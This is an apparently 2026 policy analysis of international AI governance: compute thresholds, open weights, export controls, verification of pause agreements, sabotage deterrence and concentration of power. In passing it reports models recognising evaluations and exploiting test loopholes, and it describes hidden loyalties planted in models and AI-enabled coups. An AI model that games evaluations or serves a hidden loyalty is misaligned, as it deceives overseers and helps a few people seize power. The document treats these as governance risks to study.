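The frontier rule stays cheap to run, and inspectors always know whom to visit. It works well against dangers that only the newest models pose. By month 10, however, it doesn't apply to 23 developers that can do what made the leader worth regulating. The fixed-level rule covers all 25 developers, most of which do no research of their own. Under this rule, a regulator with enough staff to audit two companies closely would have to do much lighter checks or hire many more people.

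Regulators could raise the fixed level over time without creating the same gap, if they did so only when defences had made the old level less dangerous. If they raised it because the leading developers had advanced, it would become a frontier rule again.

### What falling costs do to a compute line

The EU's threshold already separates models with similar abilities. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 is above it and DeepSeek's R1 is below it, even though R1 matched several of o1's scores four months later. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). But someone has to notice each such model and make the case for designating it.

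Regulators could instead lower the line as training gets more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10^27 FLOP. The next table uses three rates of efficiency gain, the last of which is today's threefold gain at triple the pace. It assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. (None of the sources makes this calculation.)

| Yearly fall in computation | Time until the capability needs less than 10^26 FLOP | Computation needed after three years | H100 chips needed to finish in 90 days |
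|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 12,000 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 10^24 FLOP | 320 |
| 27-fold | 8 months | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 16 |

A site with 12,000 chips draws enough power to be hard to hide, but sixteen chips fit in a couple of servers, and many universities and ordinary companies own that many. To cover the capability in the last row, a treaty would have to include a large amount of computing that has nothing to do with dangerous AI, and inspectors would have to distinguish the harmless uses from the dangerous ones.

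A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year, because developers keep training larger ones. A handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts cited by Crowell & Moring project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold would therefore add to regulators' work while missing smaller models with the same abilities.

### Poor companies and copied models

Revenue is a poor guide to danger when developers give their models away. Zhipu's open models are only months behind the best American ones, but its 2025 revenue was far below $500 million. So unless its affiliates earned much more, it would be exempt from the heavier duties in all three states even if it trained a model above the compute threshold. A government laboratory might have no revenue.

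New York's legislature anticipated copying. The original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Cooley reports that the amended version dropped this provision. The cost test would have weakened quickly anyway. DeepSeek-V3's training run reportedly cost about $5.6 million (*The Open-Weight Paradox*), and if costs fall 3.9-fold a year, an equivalent run would cost about $1.4 million a year later.

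A distillation trigger is also hard to enforce, because a regulator has to know which model's answers a developer trained on. Outsiders could not verify this in the dispute over Claude. California's definition includes the computing a developer uses to modify an existing model, but does not mention the computing behind another model's answers. A student model can therefore stay under the threshold however much computing was used to train its teacher.

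### Testing what a model can do

A capability test avoids these problems because it applies to a dangerous model however its developer made it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June, has a similar trigger. It would require reports on internal models shown to be capable of materially speeding up AI research.

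But inspectors can only test models they have access to. Members of an agreement can promise to let inspectors test their internal models, but a developer outside it hasn't promised this. Inspectors could buy access to whatever that developer sells, but it might keep a better model for itself. They could also test its open models, but usually only after it had published them, when a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

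Tests for dangerous capabilities have become less reliable. The International AI Safety Report warns that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so these capabilities could go unnoticed. It also finds that capability gains increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. Anyone who downloads an open model can do more of that work, so a model that was safe enough on release might later become unsafe. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that an open model cleared by mistake spreads worldwide.

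### More governments and more chances to refuse

With a better trigger, governments can identify which developers an agreement should cover, but they still need those developers' home countries to join. Each additional country can ask for concessions, such as access to chips, or refuse.

The more developers an agreement covers, the more likely it is that at least one will break it, even if each is reliable. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement for a year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep to it is 90% with two developers, 60% with ten and 21% with thirty. Real developers would watch one another, so one violation could lead to more, but good inspections could make every developer more likely to comply.

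The effect of a single refusal depends on what the agreement restricts. A pause in frontier training can survive for a while with a weaker developer outside it. In Gan's worked example, the members would have a year to persuade the weaker developer to join, or to cut off its chips, before it caught up. But an agreement not to publish dangerous weights fails if even one developer publishes them.

### Weights that nobody can recall

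When a violator breaks an agreement, states can often impose sanctions until it complies. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews need to be backed by a ban on models that fail, but quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights "are shared globally in minutes".

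An agreement has to prevent developers from publishing their models, and inspectors may get little warning, since a developer needs only to upload some files. After one release, the other members also have less reason to hold back models of the same strength, because they would lose customers without preventing access to models that strong.

Governments have often exempted open models from their controls. The Biden administration's export rules for model weights covered only closed models, according to Just Security, which argued that controls on open models would be easy to evade.

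On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either of two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The next day, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that let anyone download and use it, as the legal website Lawfare recounts. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

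Neither release can have been developed in response to the order, because a model like GLM-5.2 takes far longer than a day to train. GLM-5.2 was also weaker than Fable 5, but Zhipu advertised it as available across borders, and foreign customers who had just lost access to Fable 5 had a reason to try it. When a government restricts its own developers, developers elsewhere can take their customers at once, even if they need months to match the restricted models' abilities.

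### The American debate over Chinese models

The United States spent much of 2026 considering what to do about open models from developers it does not control. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, under its powers to protect supply chains, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules. The release of Kimi K3 and White House staff changes revived the idea, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

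Officials considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that brings licence requirements. They also considered issuing security warnings, and an executive order that would make American companies legally responsible for the security of any Chinese models they hosted. On 27 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations published a letter against broad restrictions on open models (Lawfare). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said people should use excellent open models (quoted in CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it has an interest in their spread. David Sacks, a White House adviser, objected that the biggest closed companies already dominate revenue from AI models and want the government to remove their competition (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking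 US access to Chinese AI models*).

By November the administration was considering a much milder plan. Reuters reported that American companies might have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). It is unclear whether even this requirement will go ahead. Officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

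Americans already use the models widely, which is one reason for caution about a ban. Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service, and the coding company behind Cursor built a model on a version of Kimi. Reuters found that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. A ban would impose costs on companies like these and, as The Decoder argues, would do little about the security risks, since attackers elsewhere could still download the same weights. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, has suggested that enough legal uncertainty would scare off regulated businesses even without a ban. He warned that if large cloud companies were scared off too, startups would be driven to "sketchier providers".

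All of these measures apply to American users. Only the developers or the Chinese government can decide not to publish a model, and Beijing has begun to consider limits. According to reporting cited by CNAS, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to a ban on public release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging system in which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the US and Chinese governments both signalled in July that they would restrict open-weight models.

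China and the United States may therefore have more room to agree than the American debate suggests. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that China's leaders have too much to lose to let anyone release a catastrophic capability they could not contain. Most of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies, so the Chinese government could stop most releases at that level. However, Cheung and Wang say China supports open weights partly to make up for its shortage of computing power, so it would be giving up something valuable. If many more countries gain equally capable developers, an agreement between the two governments will no longer be enough.

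### Using the lag to prepare

The strongest reply to these difficulties is that followers develop dangerous abilities later than leaders do. If an open model gains such an ability about six months after a closed one, defenders have about six months to prepare. Fist and colleagues recommend faster development of technologies that help society withstand AI-driven disruption. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time to manage the risks.

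A lag also eases what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. If the lag lasts a few months, governments can study what the leader's model does before other developers have one like it.

How much a six-month lead helps depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the leader's model to find flaws and write fixes before attackers have anything as good. But they still have to get the fixes to users, and Epoch AI's researchers built their Firefox attacks from fixes that users had not yet received. Defense is harder in biology. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that viruses spread by themselves while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Six months may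 be too short to do that unless governments have built the factories and stockpiles beforehand.

Faster research would give defenders more to do at once, though not necessarily less warning of any one ability, since compounding alone leaves the calendar lag unchanged. If a new danger appears every six months and takes six months to prepare for, defenders can deal with one at a time. If dangers appeared ten times as often, defenders would be working on ten at once, still with six months to prepare for each. AI systems could help with the digital part of that work but would help less with the physical part.

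Defenders also have to know that the lag has begun. Suppose a leader uses a finished model internally for four months before releasing it, and a follower matches it five months after the release. A government that heard about the model when it was finished would have nine months to prepare, but one that learned of it from the release would have only five. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal use for AI research or do not specify what companies must report. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require regular confidential reports on the risks of internal use and would give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents with internal models. Reporting duties for two or three leaders could therefore help protect against many followers, even if the followers reported nothing.

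### Rules for training, chips and hosting

The largest training runs should also remain few and easy to detect. An agreement could set a compute threshold that rises as these runs grow, so that it covers only developers with very large budgets and data centres. It would not cover developers behind the frontier, but it could limit how fast new dangers appear, and developers that mainly copy the leaders would eventually slow down too.

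Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. Chips are one candidate, since a follower needs them to train a model and to run many copies. Companies that host models are another, because a government can hold them responsible for what they run, wherever the weights came from. Chan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of data centres that do automated AI research, including ways to pause particular workloads. Such a rule could prevent a developer outside an agreement from running a million AI researchers on rented chips, if the countries with the data centres took part.

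It would do much less about someone who needs only one copy, which takes little hardware. Governments would have to counter such users with better defences and ordinary laws against hacking or making weapons. A criminal in a country that does not enforce those laws could ignore them.

Some people would also count the spread of capable models as a benefit because it could help preserve checks on power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system for pacing AI could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. Fist and colleagues want to avoid new regulators that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. A rule that held back followers but not leaders would concentrate power in this way even if nobody intended it.

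However, access to a model a few months old gives other developers only a partial check on the leader. At today's pace, a five-month-old model is still useful against the newest one, as Hugging Face found when it defended itself with GLM-5.2. If the leader were moving ten times as fast, a five-month lag would equal about four years of progress at today's pace. Many developers could then have models dangerous enough to need rules but still be too far behind to restrain the leader.

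## What one or two dominant developers would do to international rules

If only one or two developers remain at the frontier, governments know whom an agreement has to cover, and almost any criterion for coverage will include them. The difficulty is getting a dominant developer, or its home country, to accept limits and keep to them.

### Few parties and few sites

In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that states cooperate more easily in small numbers. No world government enforces agreements, so states often rely on reciprocity, in which each keeps its side as long as the others do and retaliates if they stop. To retaliate, a state has to know who cheated, be able to punish the cheater without hurting everyone else, and think the punishment worthwhile. With thirty parties, a state may not know whose chips trained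 a forbidden model, and it may hope that another state will punish the cheater. Neither problem arises when there are only two parties.

Gan applies this argument to AI and adds that the two leading powers would have a large shared stake in a pause, which also makes cooperation easier. But cooperation doesn't depend only on the number of parties. Even two rivals have rarely agreed to limit arms, while nearly every country took part in the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

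Concentration more clearly helps inspectors. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited centres. That would be a large job even in two countries. Chan and colleagues suggest embedding independent auditors in the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Governments could find enough qualified auditors for two companies much more easily than for fifty. They would also know whom to hold responsible if a frontier system caused harm.

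However, inspectors learn secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. This problem is worse when one company has methods that nobody else has, because a foreign inspector who understood them could help developers at home catch up. Anthropic has already withheld METR's most informative evidence from the public for a similar reason.

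A two-party agreement is also fragile because it ends if either party leaves. If one member leaves a thirty-party agreement, the others may decide to carry on.

### A leader with little reason to sign

A government usually limits its own developers in exchange for limits on another country's. If no other country's developers are close, it gets little in return. In Gan's scenario, where the follower is six months behind, a full-speed race between the two countries leads to a global catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and works on safety, the risk falls to 29%. If the follower stops as well, it falls to 27%. So in the first year, the follower's cooperation lowers the risk by only two percentage points. Its cooperation matters more after that. The leader can't stop alone for longer than 12 months without being behind when it resumes, but a joint pause of 24 months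 lowers the risk to 7%.

These percentages are based on assumptions rather than measurements. One assumption is that the danger ends as soon as the first country finishes building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country then stops the other. If the follower carries on, the risk is 94% after the leader's lone pause and 79% after the joint 24-month pause. A leader that doubted it could stop the follower would therefore have more reason to want an agreement.

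A developer with a large lead can more easily show restraint, since it can slow down for a while without losing its place. But that restraint would be voluntary, because outsiders would have few ways to insist on it.

Foreign governments might not even know when to press their demands. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report on CSET's expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that faster research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can see. Outsiders would then be less able to help manage the risks, and the company would gain power relative to everyone else. In the scenario that worried participants most, research speeds up enormously in secret, and the rest of the world notices only when the resulting systems start to act outside the company. Participants disagreed about how likely this was. But a foreign government that waited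 for visible proof of a company's dominance could by then have nothing left to bargain with.

The leading developer's government may see a company with the best hacking and research systems in the world as a national asset and refuse to admit foreign inspectors. It may also come to depend on the company for defence, which would make it reluctant to impose penalties. But a government has a great deal of power over a company on its territory. In June, an American licensing order made Anthropic switch off two models for every customer. If the government wanted an international agreement, it could carry out its side more easily with only one or two companies to control.

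### Checks on power inside a country

An agreement between states also relies on courts, legislatures and officials to make each government keep its promises. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could make checks between states, companies or branches of government meaningless, because checks work only if nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Someone with secret access to the best systems might, for instance, use them to persuade key decision-makers one at a time. If AI also took over the main functions of the state, a leader would need fewer people's consent to seize or keep power.

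*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove an obstacle to seizing power. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems could replace these people. A head of state or a chief executive could deploy systems that obeyed only them. Someone inside a developer could give its models a hidden loyalty, which would spread to armies and ministries as they adopted the models. A small group could also keep to itself the systems that were best at planning, hacking or weapons design. Concentration makes hidden loyalties more dangerous because a government would have few other models to buy. It also makes exclusive access easier because only a handful of people would decide who got the best systems.

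If this happened, other countries would have to deal with a group that nobody in its own country could hold to a treaty. The group might sign one and keep it, but only for as long as it wanted to.

A lead in AI research might not turn into this kind of power. Physical experiments and supply chains would still take time, and Chan and colleagues think better AI could even make relations between states more stable where defence has the advantage over attack. Armies are slow to adopt new systems and would presumably test them first. A second developer of nearly equal strength would also help, because a government could use one company's models to search the other's for hidden loyalties. That protection would fail if the same group controlled both companies.

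As safeguards, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring governments' AI systems to follow the law and giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can help them detect and contest abuses. They warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so preparations would have to begin before anyone had such systems.

### Threats of sabotage

Rivals that can't match a leader may try to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all thinking tasks, other states would expect it to gain lasting dominance over them. They would threaten to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and then, if that failed, by physical attack on its data centres. The paper expects this threat to deter every state from trying, and calls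 the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Replying to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the central claim that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome.

If this argument is right, a dominant developer has less freedom than it appears to. China, for example, could use the threat of sabotage to press for limits on an American company, even without a comparable model of its own. The threat would work best when development was concentrated, because a saboteur would have only one or two projects to stop, whereas sabotaging one of thirty developers at about the same level would achieve little.

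*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 critique of the idea that states should race to build advanced AI, accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down but argues that it probably would not last. According to the paper, AI-enabled surveillance may make covert sabotage harder, and developers may learn to protect their projects against cyberattack. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable because a government might doubt that its rival would start a war over a training run, and go ahead with the run.

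Timing is another weakness, because a rival has to recognise a dangerous project in time to act, and if *r* is well above 1, the gap widens mostly in the last few months. A government that couldn't see inside the leading company might attack too early, over a project that was never going to succeed, or too late. Bombing a data centre would also leave intact any copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere, although the developer would have fewer chips to run them on.

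The prediction may hold even if deterrence fails. Chan and colleagues, who cite the paper, expect that the prospect of a decisive lead could tempt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. They recommend that countries make clear in advance whether and how they would deter one another from scaling up automated research, and rehearse such a crisis in war games. The threat may help a treaty most by letting a leader gain a promise that others won't attack it if it signs.

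### How much time a rival has to respond

With two near-equals in different countries, each has something to offer the other, so the bargaining is more balanced. The trouble is that each could also overtake the other quickly by cheating. Gan studies this with a game in which a leading country and a following one agree to stop developing stronger AI but continue their safety research. Each country gets a score that depends on what both do:

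| What a country does | Its score if the rival pauses | Its score if the rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, each country scores higher by advancing, whether or not the other does, so both race and score 1.0. With inspections, a country that secretly advances may be caught in time for its rival to resume. The two then race again, and the cheating country scores 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, cheating scores about 2.5 on average (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), no more than complying.

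For the leader, "in time" means before the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped. Gan assumes that inspections uncover an ongoing violation at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance of finding one within a window of *w* months is then

1 − e^(−mw)

so a window half as long requires twice the monitoring. In the main example, the follower has much less computing power, is six months behind and depends heavily on copying, and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, and did all its own research, would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

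Both countries must also expect to gain more from cooperating than they lose from monitoring. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Each would lose about 0.86 from monitoring in the main example, but about 2.3 if the follower had equal computing power, so the agreement could never start in that case. It could start if the loss were halved, but by Gan's formulas the agreement would then be worth keeping for only about five months (the paper does not give this figure).

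It would end so soon because chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months even while research is paused, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years of full compliance. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that after 18.9 months.

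| The two countries | Window at the start | Window after a year | Agreement worthwhile until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, with little computing power | 12 months | 8.6 months | Month 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with half the leader's computing power and no copying | 6 months | 3.3 months | Never |
| Follower six months behind, with equal computing power and no copying | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | Never |
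| Equals, where a six-month lead would be decisive | 6 months | 3.3 months | Never |
| Equals, where a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12 months | 7.0 months | Month 12.4 |
| Equals, where an 18-month lead would be decisive | 18 months | 11.2 months | Month 22.8 |

In the last three rows, the window is the time a cheating country would need to build a lead large enough to give it power over the other. These rows need a different definition because a country that cheats against an exact equal is ahead at once. If any lead were decisive, monitoring could not prevent cheating, so an agreement between equals is possible only if a country would need a large lead to gain that power.

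Two nearly equal rivals are therefore easier to bring into negotiations than one dominant leader, but harder to hold to an agreement. A very unequal pair would also have trouble reaching or keeping one. The main example assumes that each country would end up with half of the control over the future if they raced. If the leader expects 60%, the agreement is worthwhile only until month 2.9. Above about 62%, the same formulas imply that it could not start at all. The follower would refuse, because a pause would preserve its weak position while a successful breakout could still give it full control. The leader would be more willing than in the equal case, because a pause would protect its advantage and make a catastrophe less likely.

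The leader would be this keen only if it believed that a race is dangerous. Gan's scores are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both pause. A leader that thought racing added no danger would gain only 0.6 from the agreement, all of it from saved development costs. It would refuse, because monitoring would cost it 0.86.

Most of these numbers are illustrative, and changing them can change the result. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk of catastrophe in a race, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race. Its threat to resume would not be credible until safety research had made a race less deadly, and the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a serious loss. In the main example, a follower that cheated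 from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after the pause ended.

With the minimum monitoring needed to deter a calculating government, 68% of secret attempts to cheat would still succeed if anyone made them. Reducing that share to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for.

Negotiators could still make an agreement last longer. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the main example's agreement worthwhile until at least month 31.8, the end of the period the game covers. At the original cost, the agreement would last until month 25.5 if both countries also committed to the same safety research and inspectors verified it. Limiting new chips would address the cause more directly, since the window shrinks only because computing power grows. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would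 probably need some combination of these measures.

### What excluded states could demand

The three companies at the frontier today are all American. If one or two of them pulled away, the United States could use domestic law to settle the competition between them, and no other country, including China, would have a developer at the frontier. Those countries would have good reason to ask for prompt warning of accidents, notice of what the leading developers' internal models could do, and early access to their best defensive tools. They might also want a say in how fast development went, which would be much harder to get.

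Other countries' strongest leverage may be hardware. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle attach conditions to future supplies, although both depend on the United States in other ways. But withholding supplies would work slowly, because the leader would still have its existing chips. If software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, those chips might be enough to produce one.

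Governments can also influence a developer through its access to customers. The European Union can fine a developer that sells there or exclude it from the market, and losing European revenue would matter to a company with huge computing bills. It would matter less to a company that kept its best model for its own research and had investors or a government willing to pay. Countries also depend on foreign developers. The June licensing order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers too, and their governments had no part in that decision.

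States with strong armed forces or intelligence services could threaten sabotage, but most countries have neither the means nor the wish to do so. Those countries would do better to bargain early, while the leading developer still needs their chips and customers and several rivals are close enough to compete for them.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

In September, the heads of two leading companies showed how quickly a small group can agree on general terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier development needed to be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario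 Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, which trails both companies, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic has since gone further on its own by pausing general releases and delaying a training run, but it can't keep this up for long without weakening its position. The lead has passed between developers so often that Anthropic has much less room to hold back than the leader in Gan's main example.

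On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceX's AI arm) signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Six signatures were enough to include every American company at or near the frontier, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press separately reported that Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. At least for now, the US government has legal power over all three leading companies but does not want to use that power to slow them down.

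After a September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel would give China early warning when something goes wrong at an American company, which is one of the things an excluded state would want. It would also slightly reduce the danger of sabotage, since a government that can ask about an alarming event is less likely to assume the worst. But talking about incidents falls far short of a pause like the one Gan describes, which would need inspectors, limits on training and an agreed response to cheating.

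Other countries have had less. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei, who head two of the three leading companies, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The briefing gave council members no right to inspect either company.
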